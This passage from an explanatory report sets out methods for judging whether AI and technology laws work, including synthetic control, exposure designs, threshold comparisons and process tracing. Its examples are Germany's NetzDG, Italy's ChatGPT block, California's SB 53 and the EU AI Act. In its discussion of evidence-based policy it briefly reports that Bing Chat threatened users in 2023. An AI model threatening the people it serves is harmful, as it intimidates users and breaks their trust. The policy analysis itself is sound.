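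Gueorguieva and colleagues used a two-way fixed effects model and found no overall association between the laws and the amount of AI content. Candidates for federal office used slightly less of it under a state law, while those for state and local office showed no detectable difference. Three separate tests have about a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive, so the federal result needs confirmation. The researchers say none of this is evidence that the laws changed behaviour.

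In another of their models, which did not isolate changes within each state, estimated AI content was about 15 per cent higher for candidates subject to a ban than for those with no law. An evaluator who relied on this model alone might have concluded that bans encourage AI use.

The larger problem is that the study counts AI-made content whether or not it is deceptive, while most of these laws cover only "materially deceptive" content. A campaign that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot adds to the measured amount, even though the laws don't restrict this. If one AI-made item in 100 is deceptive and a ban eliminates all the deceptive ones, the total falls by 1 per cent, which is probably too small a change for this study to detect. The researchers also left out video, where many deepfakes appear. A closer measure would be the number of deceptive items per 1,000 campaign posts, judged by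 reviewers who don't know which state each item came from.

In a student thesis, Ion compared France, which is under the EU's AI Act, with the United Kingdom, which has no equivalent law. Ion reports that the share of businesses using AI was 35 percentage points lower where a policy existed. Like most of the GDPR findings, this one concerns a possible downside of regulation. The comparison has only one country on each side, so anything else that changed in either country at the same time could have produced the gap. A difference this large after one year of the policy is also a reason to doubt the comparison.

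Frontier AI laws will be harder to study by comparing states, even when more states have them. A developer that strengthens its safeguards to comply with California's SB 53 will probably release the same model in Texas, so an evaluator who subtracts the change in Texas from the change in California could subtract the law's own effect.

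## What to do when the rule reaches everyone at once

A comparison of California with Texas will understate the effect of SB 53 if developers sell the same improved models in both states. Suppose the law reduces serious incidents in California from 10 to 6 per million users. If incidents in Texas also fall from 10 to 6, the estimated effect is zero. If they fall from 10 to 7 there, the estimate is a reduction of 1 per million instead of 4.

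A rule looks more effective than it is when it pushes harm into the place used for comparison. If fraudsters respond to a labelling rule for cloned voices by phoning people in the next state instead, fraud might fall from 10 to 8 cases per 100,000 residents in the state with the rule and rise from 10 to 12 in the other. An evaluator comparing the two states would report that the rule prevented 4 cases per 100,000, when it prevented 2 in its own state and, if the states have equal populations, none overall.

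Companies also act before a law takes effect, which economists call *anticipation*. For example, a developer might have 20 incidents in the year before legislators publish a draft, 14 in the year between the draft and the start date, and 12 in the first year under the law. If nothing else changed, the law prevented 8 incidents a year, but comparing only the last two years would show a drop of 2. An evaluator can use the year before the draft as the baseline, but more other things will have changed over the longer period. Anticipation can also make the law's effect look too large, if companies rush to do something before the law makes it harder.

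When two rules take effect at the same time, their effects are hard to separate. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, a grace period for older AI systems to mark their output as AI-generated ended the same day. If fewer fake intimate images circulate in 2027, an evaluator who credits the ban alone will wrongly include any part of the drop that marking caused. Evaluators can partly check for this by also tracking forged pictures of fully clothed politicians, which the marking duty covers but the ban does not.

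The American laws overlap even more. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that California's SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, so a developer that already complies with it may have little left to change when New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Comparing outcomes before and after that date will probably show a small effect, which would be a fair estimate of what New York's law added but would understate what the state laws achieve together.

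An evaluator with no unaffected group for comparison can still use differences in how strongly a rule affects people, when it affects them, and which firms it covers.

### Towns that saw more of the banned content

An *exposure design* compares units that a universal rule affects more with units it affects less. The best-known example for a technology rule concerns Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which took effect nationwide in October 2017. Social media platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany faced fines of up to €50 million for failing to promptly remove hateful content that users had reported.

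Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, expected the removal of anti-refugee posts to matter most in towns where many people had been reading them. They estimated how many residents of each of 4,466 municipalities followed the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party whose page was a hub for such posts. They then tracked 10,080 anti-refugee incidents from 2016 to 2019, ranging from damage to refugee housing to assault. After the law, a town whose follower rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between a town and the average) had about 1 per cent fewer incidents than it would have had if it had followed the trend of less exposed towns.

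The 1 per cent may be too low. The researchers transformed the incident counts with a function that behaves like a logarithm only when counts are large, and most towns had no incidents in a typical quarter. On the transformed scale, incidents fell by 0.009 from an average of 0.12, which is closer to 7 or 8 per cent. The researchers report that the finding holds with plain counts, and an evaluator would do better to present those results first.

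The design assumes that incidents in more and less exposed towns would have followed parallel trends without the law, and their trends were similar before it. The researchers also examined two rival explanations. Refugee arrivals had slowed after an EU deal with Turkey in March 2016, more than a year too early to explain the change. A federal election came just before the law, in September 2017, but incidents rose in towns where many people voted for the AfD, relative to other towns, and fell in towns where many followed it on Facebook. Any other event that explained the result would have had to raise incidents in the first kind of town and lower them in the second, which is hard to imagine.

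Early action by platforms is less of a worry because the quarterly figures show no sign of a fall in incidents before October. The government published a draft in March 2017, and fines began in January 2018. If platforms had started removing posts in the spring, some of the benefit would have come before October, and the estimate would be too small.

The design can't measure the law's total effect. If incidents fell by 0, 1 and 2 per cent in towns with low, medium and high exposure, the estimate is 1 percentage point per step. The estimate would be the same if they fell by 5, 6 and 7 per cent. To calculate a national figure, an evaluator has to assume that the law had no effect in some group of towns. That assumption may be wrong, because people who have never opened the AfD's page can still be victims of those who have.

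The explanation for the fall is also less certain than the fall itself. In a later summary, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) wrote that NetzDG disrupted "the channels that turn hatred into violence". The evidence is that the effect was twice as large for attacks by groups, which need coordination, as for attacks by individuals. But the researchers could establish the number of attackers in only 9 per cent of incidents. Group attacks were also more common to begin with, so they may not have fallen by a larger proportion. A survey found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees, so a change in attitudes, at least, is unlikely to explain the fall.

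### Two counts of online hatred

Online measures of the same law's effects seem to give different results. Jiménez Durán and colleagues used software to score the toxicity of about 277,000 refugee-related posts on Twitter. After the law, toxicity fell by 19 per cent among the quarter of users who had been most toxic before it, and by 5 per cent among followers of the AfD. The smaller figure is safer to rely on because the researchers identified AfD followers by the account they followed, not by their earlier toxicity. People chosen for unusually high scores in one period tend to score lower in the next even if nothing happens.

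The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, worked with a campaign group to analyse more than 1.6 million far-right posts made between February 2017 and February 2018. The institute's *New research analyses impact of far-right campaigns in Germany* (2018) reported that openly racist, anti-Muslim and antisemitic posts fell after the law came into effect, while posts in coordinated hate campaigns rose from about 90,000 a month to about 300,000.

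Openly racist posts fell, as one would expect if the law worked, but the Institute describes no comparison group, so it can't show that the law caused either change. One of the campaigns was named after Kandel, a town where an asylum seeker had killed a 15-year-old girl in December 2017, and would probably have spread under any law. Much of the campaigning may also have been legal, and NetzDG didn't require platforms to remove legal posts. A rise in lawful campaigning is weak evidence of whether the law met its aim, though it does show that the aim was narrower than ending organised hatred.

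Jiménez Durán and colleagues' data are also closer to the Institute's than the headlines suggest. They found that AfD followers and the most toxic users posted more about refugees after the law, but in milder language. If average toxicity falls by 5 per cent and the number of posts rises by 20 per cent, readers see 14 per cent more total toxicity. An evaluator should therefore report volume and tone separately.

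Neither study settles whether the law did too much harm to free speech. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no rise in online discussion of censorship, but an index based on expert opinion ranked Germany third for freedom of expression in 2016 and seventeenth in 2020. They say it is unclear whether NetzDG caused the drop.

An evaluator of a frontier AI law could rank regions by how many people used the covered developers' models before the law, then test whether AI-assisted fraud fell most where use was highest. This test shares a weakness with comparisons between states, because regions with many users probably also adopt new tools sooner, which would hide some of the law's benefit. As a placebo test, the evaluator could repeat the analysis on a harm the models cannot affect, such as theft of parked cars. That would help detect general differences in crime, but not differences in how fast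 people adopt AI.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

A sudden ban allows a sharper comparison of outcomes before and after. At the start of April 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT over its handling of personal data. Access returned on 28 April. Italians had almost no warning, so they could hardly adjust in advance, and researchers could compare them with people in neighbouring countries, who kept the service.

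Three papers studied how Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban affected programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released within three weeks of the ban, reported that output had fallen by about half for two working days. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) looked at a longer period and reached a third conclusion.

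| Study | Developers | Period | Main finding on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days before and two after | New software releases down by about half |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No significant overall change; less experienced developers did more |
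| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Down 6.4% without ChatGPT |

The first result, a halving of releases for two days, rested on rare events. It applied only to developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and about 24 in every 1,000 of them issued a release on a given day. The sample had fewer than 1,000 such Italians, so halving that rate for two days means about two dozen missing releases. Three broader measures of the same people's activity showed no significant change. A newspaper could accurately have reported that the ban halved output, did nothing, or helped beginners.

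The differences need not be errors. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software takes weeks to design, code and test, so a few days may be too short to reveal a loss. But a longer window leaves more time for other events in Italy to affect the results. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked for this in their larger study by pretending that the ban had started a week earlier, and by examining the week before Easter in the previous year. They found little in either case.

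All three also measured the effect of an incomplete ban on one product. Developers could get around it with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, stayed available. The estimates are therefore too small as a measure of how useful ChatGPT is to programmers, but a measure of how much the block harmed Italy's programmers should reflect these alternatives.

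Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, a statement of 12 April 2023, lists what OpenAI had to do before access could return. The company had to explain how it used personal data, rely on consent or a legitimate interest to train its models on users' data, let people object or have errors corrected or deleted, and ask users their age. The GitHub studies cover none of these points, and the Garante had not acted to change how much code Italians wrote. Kreitmeir and Raschky reasonably ask governments to weigh the economic cost of such bans, but judging this one also requires figures such as how many people used the new right to object and how many chats OpenAI left out of training as a result.

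Comparing Italy with France gives a fairly clean measure of the temporary harm from Italy's block on ChatGPT, but almost no measure of its lasting benefit. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI introduced an opt-out form for all European users. If a tenth of users in each country filled it in, the difference between the two countries would be zero, however much the block had achieved.

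### Using the EU's postponement

Evaluators can treat a delay as the reverse of a ban, because it removes a duty that firms were expecting. The EU, for example, postponed some AI Act duties and left others unchanged.

| Duty under the AI Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for AI safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
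| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclosing chatbots, and labelling deepfakes from new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

An evaluator could compare makers of hiring software, who got 16 more months to comply, with makers of customer-service chatbots, who got no extension. The outcome might be the share of firms in each group that had tested their product against the coming requirements. If testing slowed after the postponement among hiring-software firms but not among chatbot firms, the hiring-software firms had probably been testing because of the deadline.

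The estimated effect of the delay depends on the start date of the comparison. Euronews reported the planned delay on 19 November 2025, more than eight months before the original deadline, but it became law only on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline. An evaluator who starts the comparison in July would count eight months of slackening as normal behaviour and underestimate the effect. Firms also could not be sure during those months that the delay would pass, so cautious ones presumably kept working to comply, which shrinks the estimate further.

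The European Union postponed the duties mainly because technical standards were late, not because discrimination had risen or fallen, which supports the comparison. But the lack of standards may have slowed firms down whatever the deadline. That would affect hiring software more than chatbots, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the slowdown to the postponement.

The exemption for systems already on the market will also give firms a reason to launch before the duties start. If providers normally launch 10 hiring tools a month and bring 20 launches forward from the six months after 2 December 2027 to the six months before, an evaluator would count 80 launches before and 40 after, and might report that the Act had halved innovation. Yet providers would have launched 120 tools over the whole year, the same number as without the Act. Comparing longer periods, or leaving out the months closest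 to the deadline, reduces this error. The early launches are still worth reporting, because those products escaped the requirements.

### Firms either side of a legal limit

Some rules apply only above a threshold, and firms just above it may closely resemble firms just below. Under SB 53, a developer with $510 million in annual revenue has to publish a safety framework, while a similar one with $490 million does not. Comparing firms just above and just below the threshold is called a *regression discontinuity design*. It assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold and that firms can't choose their side of it.

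The usual obstacle is a lack of similar cases that the rule does not cover. Germany's NetzDG had a threshold of two million users, but Jiménez Durán and colleagues could not compare platforms close to it because traffic estimates for small sites were too imprecise. They instead compared Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, which the law covered, with Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, which it did not. They measured how the traffic gap between the two groups changed in Germany, then subtracted the change in the same gap in other rich countries. The covered platforms gained about 8 per cent more users, which is evidence against the fear that moderation would drive people away. But Netflix is not much like Twitter, so the result depends far more on the comparison with other countries than on the threshold.

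Comparing developers just above and just below a threshold is even harder when the threshold is based on computing power, because only a handful of companies train models anywhere near 10^26 operations. Outsiders usually have to estimate a model's computing power, and an error of a factor of two can put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. Such mistakes mix the two groups and push the estimated effect of the rule towards zero. Even a good estimate of the effect would describe a developer that only just qualifies, and might not apply to one training models with ten times as much computing power.

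Company-size limits in the EU offer more cases. Lawmakers extended some paperwork relief from small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones, partly so that growing companies would not suddenly face the rules for large enterprises. Thousands of European firms are near these limits. But comparing firms on either side of a limit would show only the effect of the paperwork relief, and that effect may be mixed with those of other EU laws that use the same limits.

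Some firms will stay just below a limit on purpose, which is called bunching. An evaluator can look for it by counting firms or models in equal bands on either side of the limit. If each band usually holds about nine new models a year, and the band just below a computing limit holds 16 while the one just above holds 2, developers probably made about seven models slightly smaller to avoid the law. There is little public evidence so far that AI developers do this, and the small number of large training runs would make it hard to prove.

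Bunching, where companies stay just below the limit to avoid the duties, can bias the comparison in either direction. If the companies that do this are careless, they make the group below the limit look dangerous, and the law appears to improve safety more than it does. If they are careful companies that cannot afford the lawyers, the law appears less effective than it is. Leaving out the firms closest to the limit helps, but it also removes the most comparable ones. Evaluators should report the number of avoiders separately, since a company that trains a smaller model may have reduced the risk or only escaped supervision.

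### Building a comparison from several countries

If no single country resembles the one with the rule, an evaluator can combine several into a *synthetic control*, as the study of deepfake sites did with sections of the same website. Suppose a country had 10, 12 and 14 incidents in the three years before a rule. Country A had 8, 10 and 12, and country B had 14, 16 and 18. A mix of two-thirds A and one-third B matches the first country's record exactly. In the following year A has 13 incidents and B has 19, so the mix gives 15. If the country with the rule has 12, the rule prevented an estimated 3 incidents.

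The method assumes that the mix of countries would have kept tracking the country with the rule, and that the rule had no effect on the countries in the mix. Jiménez Durán and colleagues built a synthetic Germany from 21 countries with hate crime records from 2009 to 2020. They estimated that the NetzDG law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year, or 0.03 per 10,000 residents. They counted only violent hate crimes, because the law itself could change how many online offences people reported. They also dropped countries that changed how they counted hate crimes after the law.

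Lithuania, a country of fewer than three million people, made up about 55 per cent of the synthetic Germany. That looks odd, though the researchers got similar results without Lithuania. They then repeated the calculation for each of the other countries in turn, as if that country had passed the law. Germany's result had a p-value of 0.045, or one in 22, the lowest possible with 22 countries. The researchers also checked homicides, which the law should not change, and found no effect.

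Kreitmeir and Raschky used the same method to study Italians' attempts to get round the ChatGPT block. On the first working day of the block, Google's index of interest in VPNs, which runs from 0 to 100, was about 52 points higher in Italy than in a synthetic Italy built from other EU countries. Over the week, the number of people using a hard-to-block form of the anonymity network Tor was about 9 per cent higher. The method suits this question because other Europeans could still use ChatGPT, so they had no new reason to look for a way round a block.

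Synthetic control, which compares a place that has a rule with a weighted mix of places that don't, is much less promising for frontier safety rules than for rules with local effects, such as a duty on employers in one country to tell applicants that software is assessing them. A developer that changes its model for SB 53 usually changes it in every country in the mix.

### Following the documents

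When no comparison works, an evaluator can investigate why one company changed its behavior, a method political scientists call process tracing. Dated documents can show that the change came after a legal demand, matched its details and probably would not have happened otherwise.

The Italian case is well documented. The Garante announced the block on 31 March 2023, ordered specific measures on 11 April and set a deadline of 30 April for most of them. It said access would return only if OpenAI complied. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that on 28 April the Garante said OpenAI had sent a note setting out measures to meet its requests, and that some of these measures also reached users outside Europe. Without the order, OpenAI could still have added a privacy notice that month, but it is unlikely to have matched the regulator's list so closely within days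 of the deadline.

How strongly a document supports the claim that a law caused a change depends on how much more likely the document would be to exist if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that SB 53 led a developer to adopt a new shutdown test. A document that would be twice as likely to exist if the law had led to the test raises those odds to two to one.

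1. The developer's published framework cites the law. The evaluator thinks this is 90 per cent likely if the law caused the change and 60 per cent likely if it didn't, because lawyers add such citations anyway. The odds rise to 1.5 to 1.
2. An internal memo shows that managers rejected the test a year earlier and approved it after the law passed, giving the law as the reason. The evaluator thinks such a memo is 40 per cent likely if the law caused the change and 4 per cent likely if it didn't. The odds rise to 15 to 1, or a probability of about 94 per cent.

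The percentages are judgements, and the multiplication is valid only if neither document makes the other more likely for some other reason. Even so, the calculation shows why many published frameworks that all cite the law can be weaker evidence than one candid memo. Companies choose what to publish, and a developer that wants to please its regulator will say it made changes to comply with the law even if it had already planned them. An evaluator should therefore ask for budget requests, test plans and earlier drafts, and look for evidence against the law being the cause, such as a plan for the same test that predates the bill.

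Documents can also show anticipation, such as work that began when a bill was still in committee, and effects that official enforcement figures miss. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land reported that the judgment rested almost entirely on a procedural point. Someone counting surviving fines would conclude that the Garante achieved nothing, but documents from April 2023 show that OpenAI changed its service at the regulator's demand.

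Evidence that a company changed its practices doesn't show whether harm fell, so the harm needs its own measure. When ChatGPT became available again in Italy, the Garante, the country's data protection authority, was still asking OpenAI for a working age-verification system. A signed plan for that system would be good evidence that the regulator had influenced OpenAI, but almost no evidence about how many children were still using ChatGPT.

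## Fixing the measures in advance and stating the verdict

The evaluator of the voice-cloning rule could reach either verdict by choosing between absolute figures and percentages. Adding a choice of three outcomes and two comparison groups would give 12 possible tests. If the tests were independent, a rule with no effect would produce at least one statistically significant result 46 per cent of the time. In practice the tests would overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above the 5 per cent that readers assume.

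The remedy is to publish a short plan before any results arrive, and preferably before the rule takes effect. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* describes a similar proposal by Joseph Aldy of the Harvard Kennedy School, under which agencies would explain in the preamble to each major US regulation how they will reassess it later.

### A plan for an invented law

The country, the law and every number in this example are invented. The law requires companies that let AI agents make payments for customers to report serious incidents to a regulator within 72 hours, the same deadline as in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the most capable AI models. The regulator then lists each fault on a closed register so that other companies using the same agent can switch off the faulty feature. Legislators want fewer customers to lose money through payments they never approved.

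| Entry | The evaluators' choice | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target outcome | Wrongful payments by AI agents, from bank records | Judging the law by the number of incident reports |
| Unit | Payments per 100,000 customers using such agents, compared in percentages | Mistaking growth in use for growth in harm, or picking the more flattering unit |
| Baseline data | Three years of bank records, plus random checks of company logs, before the law starts | Having nothing to compare the results with |
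| Comparison | Five named countries with similar agents and no such law | Choosing countries after seeing how they fared |
| Promised effect | 20 per cent fewer wrongful payments than without the law | Calling any fall a success |
| Date of judgment | Third year of enforcement, with a report six months later | Stopping when the figures happen to look good |
| Evaluator | A university team whose report the regulator cannot edit | Letting the regulator mark its own work |

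Officials are most likely to leave out the promised effect, because a number can embarrass them later. In this example, the drafters estimated that 40 per cent of wrongful payments came from faults that one company had found but others had not yet switched off. They expected the register to halve the time the others took to switch them off, which would cut wrongful payments by 20 per cent (0.4 × 0.5). The evaluators can later check both estimates. They should also calculate the minimum detectable effect in advance, and choose a later date or a more common outcome if three years of records would be too few to detect a 20 per cent fall.

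A fixed date stops evaluators from checking every year and announcing the first good result. With five yearly checks of the accumulating data, chance alone would produce a significant result about 14 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. The evaluation period should start when enforcement does. The California Privacy Protection Agency missed its legal deadlines for writing rules, according to Frazier, and a court delayed the rules' start. An evaluator who counted from the original date would have included months with no enforceable rules.

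Evaluators also need a fallback, because a comparison group can disappear. According to the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would override. If the bill passed, a study comparing those states with the rest would lose its contrast. Congress may never pass it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

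Evaluators will sometimes have to change the plan, for example if banks alter how they record disputed payments. They should date each change, give the reason, and still report the result under the original plan if they can.

### What a null result can show

Suppose two rules were each meant to cut harm by 20 per cent, and the evaluators of both reported "no significant effect". The first rule's estimated effect was an 8 per cent fall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 30 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise. The second rule's was a 2 per cent fall, with an interval from a 7 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. Both intervals include zero, but only the second rules out a 20 per cent fall.

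An evaluator should therefore compare the interval with the promise as well as with zero.

| Estimate (95% interval) | Could the effect be zero? | Could it be the promised −20%? | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8% (−30% to +14%) | Yes | Yes | The study cannot show whether the rule kept its promise or did nothing |
| −2% (−7% to +3%) | Yes | No | The rule did not deliver the promised fall, and any benefit was probably below 7% |
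| −18% (−26% to −10%) | No | Yes | The rule reduced harm by an amount consistent with the promise |
| −10% (−17% to −2%) | No | No | The rule reduced harm, but by less than promised |

The study with the wide interval had little chance of testing the promise. Its standard error was about 11 percentage points, so its minimum detectable effect was a fall of about 31 per cent. The evaluators would have needed about 19 times as much data to make the interval as narrow as the other one.

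A rule that falls short of its promised effect can still be worth having, since a 5 per cent fall in a common and serious harm could justify a cheap rule. Every wording in the table also depends on a sound comparison group.

### Three questions before the verdict

An estimate of harm cannot show why a rule fell short, so evaluators should also ask whether firms followed the rule and whether their conduct changed. The answer to each question can be yes, no or unclear. In the harm column below, "no" means that the data rule out the promised fall in harm. If the interval is too wide to rule it out, the answer is "unclear".

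| Did firms follow the rule? | Did conduct change? | Did harm fall because of it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule worked, by the amount estimated |
| Yes | Yes | No | Firms applied the rule and it did not work |
| Yes | No | No | Firms complied on paper only |
| No | No | No | Firms never applied the rule, so nobody has tested the idea |
| Yes | Yes | Unclear | The rule changed conduct, but its benefit is unproven |
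| Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No verdict yet |

New York's Local Law 144 belongs in the last row, because outsiders cannot tell which employers it covers.

A rule that firms don't follow can look like an ineffective rule. Suppose a testing requirement cuts harm by 30 per cent at companies that comply, but only a tenth do. If all companies cause similar amounts of harm, the total falls by 3 per cent. A critic could cite that figure as proof that testing doesn't work, when the country needs more inspectors to raise compliance. If nine-tenths of companies complied, harm would fall by 27 per cent.

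If a rule changes nothing at companies that don't comply, evaluators can estimate its effect at compliant companies by dividing the overall effect by the share that complied. With 10 per cent compliance, an overall fall of 3 per cent implies a fall of 30 per cent at compliant companies (3 ÷ 0.1 = 30). The division also makes the interval ten times wider, so an overall interval from a fall of 8 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent becomes one from a fall of 80 per cent to a rise of 20 per cent, which is too wide to be useful.

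If companies applied the rule but harm did not fall, hiring more inspectors would only increase enforcement of a rule that does not work. Legislators should look for the step in the theory of change that failed, or repeal the rule.

### The invented law after three years

In the third year of the invented law, companies filed 280 incident reports, up from 100 in the year before it took effect. Random checks of company logs showed that companies had reported 70 per cent of serious incidents, up from 20 per cent, so serious incidents had fallen from about 500 to about 400. Most companies were following the law.

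Companies also became quicker to switch off a feature after another company had found a fault in it. They took an average of 30 days before the law and 9 days in its third year. In the comparison countries the time fell from 30 days to 24. Measured against those 24 days, the law appears to have cut the time by 62.5 per cent, more than the drafters expected.

In the country with the law, wrongful payments fell from 50 to 36 per 100,000 customers. In the comparison countries they fell by a fifth, from 40 to 32, so the evaluators would have expected a fall from 50 to 40 without the law. The actual rate was 10 per cent lower than that, with an interval from 2 to 17 per cent lower. The verdict is that companies followed the law and changed their conduct, and wrongful payments were about 10 per cent lower than expected without the law, half the reduction legislators had promised.

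The plan also helps to explain the shortfall. Companies beat the drafters' target for switching off features, so the drafters must have been wrong about the share of wrongful payments that came from faults another company had already found. They put it at 40 per cent. If a 62.5 per cent cut in the delay reduced wrongful payments by only 10 per cent, the share was about 16 per cent (0.16 × 0.625 = 0.10). Stricter reporting deadlines would therefore achieve little, since even an instant switch-off would prevent only 16 per cent of wrongful payments, and legislators need another tool for the rest.

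Whether the law is worth its cost is a separate question. With 20 million customers, the country would have had 8,000 wrongful payments that year without the law, which prevented about 800 of them. At an average loss of €5,000, that saved customers €4 million, with a range from €0.8 million to €6.8 million. If compliance costs €3 million a year, the law probably pays for itself, but the evaluators can't be sure.

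### Who has to prove the case

The invented law dealt with thousands of payments, but when a harm is rare, the decision to keep or repeal a rule can depend almost entirely on who has to prove the case. If the rule meant to halve serious incidents from two a year to one did work, a study with five years of data on each side would detect the effect only about a quarter of the time, so a government that drops unproven rules would probably drop it. If the rule did nothing, a study would have about the same chance of ruling out the promised halving, so a government that keeps rules until someone disproves them would probably keep it.

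In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments neglect some risks when they demand too much evidence. They were responding to critics such as California's governor, who had opposed an earlier safety bill partly because it addressed harms nobody had yet observed. They say the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to study. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

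A clean record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986, and nine successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent.

The argument depends on a distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, and *process* rules, which limit how they do it. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it does not justify postponing process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for governments, including model registration, risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU had enacted an incident-reporting duty.

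Critics object that the disclosure duties would burden developers. Supporters reply that the largest companies had already promised to do some of the most demanding ones. Supporters also reply to the fear that disclosure would lead to stricter rules, saying it would do so only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. The second reply is stronger, because a large company's voluntary promise shows little about how much the same duty would burden a small one. Neither reply justifies keeping a reporting rule indefinitely if nobody uses the reports.

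Advocates of automatic expiry start from that last problem. A 1980 US law requires federal agencies to plan and carry out reviews of their rules' real effects. The Regulatory Review's *The Biden Administration Should Not Sunset the Sunset Rule* says that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) went 40 years without a formal plan for these reviews. An opinion article in The Hill adds that 85 per cent of the department's regulations from before 1990 had never been edited. In January 2021 HHS published a rule under which its regulations would expire after 10 years unless reviewed.

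Supporters of expiry argue that agencies are able to find out whether their rules work but have no reason to check. Cicero Institute's *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* argues that agencies usually review their own rules with little outside oversight. It recommends that rules expire automatically and that agencies offer equal or greater justification to renew them. Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued in a comment on the HHS proposal that the threat of expiry seems to prompt more careful reviews. On this view, the agency should bear the burden of justifying a rule because it has the staff and the data, while small firms pay to comply every year whether or not anyone checks the results.

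Frazier gives the example of US rules that require a long-haul trucker to place warning triangles on the road behind a stopped lorry, which makes little sense for a lorry with no driver. Frazier expects AI laws to become outdated in the same way, so that a sensible duty on today's chatbots could become pointless within a few years.

Each side has a good point about a different kind of rule. For a common harm such as wrongful payments, it is reasonable to expect a rule's defenders to prove a benefit, because the data exist. For catastrophes, the same demand would eliminate good rules along with bad ones, so defenders should instead have to show that conduct changed and that stand-in measures improved. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also takes a broad view of evidence, which it says should include modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. Defenders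 of a process rule should have to prove its value early, because officials can say within a year or two whether they learned anything from it.

### Review clauses and expiry clauses

Legislators can write the burden of proof into a law by deciding what happens if nobody acts.

| Clause | If nobody acts | What it gives the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | The rule continues | Opponents get a date and a public report to argue from |
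| Expiry clause | The rule ends | Supporters can win votes from doubters who would reject a permanent rule |
| Automatic renewal | The rule or power continues for another period | Opponents get regular chances to object |
| Sunrise clause | The rule never starts | Supporters can press for the staff and money that enforcement needs |

Review clauses often lead to no changes. Frazier reports that nine US agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or eliminated text in 90 per cent of them. Frazier infers from the later figure that legislators probably get many statutes wrong too. But clarifying a rule's text doesn't mean the rule had failed, and agencies may have chosen to review the rules they already wanted to change.

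Expiry clauses have the opposite fault, because they can let a good rule end through neglect. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, argued that HHS could not lawfully repeal the regulations implementing the Affordable Care Act but could end them under its expiry rule by not reviewing them. Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules* recommends that agencies state in each new regulation that they do not expect it to expire without further rulemaking. Frazier, who favours expiry clauses, concedes that legislators sometimes promise a faithful review to win over opponents and then let a temporary law become permanent.

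The evidence on expiry clauses is mixed. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* found large gains in some early-adopting US states and small or negative effects in others, and the average shrank when the researchers excluded poorly matched states. Only four states had expiry clauses for individual rules, so the evidence on such clauses is thinner. Economic gains also cannot show whether the expired rules had been protecting anyone.

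A law's expiry date has to fall after its evaluation. A three-year expiry clause would have ended the invented law six months before the evaluators reported. According to the Cato Institute, the draft Great American AI Act, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, had a three-year limit on its provisions for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This federal center would have briefed Congress on companies' incident reports, so the record could have stopped just as it became long enough to use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft's restriction on state laws would also have lasted three years. Legislators who want duties to expire should let data collection continue after they do, so that evaluators can see what happens.

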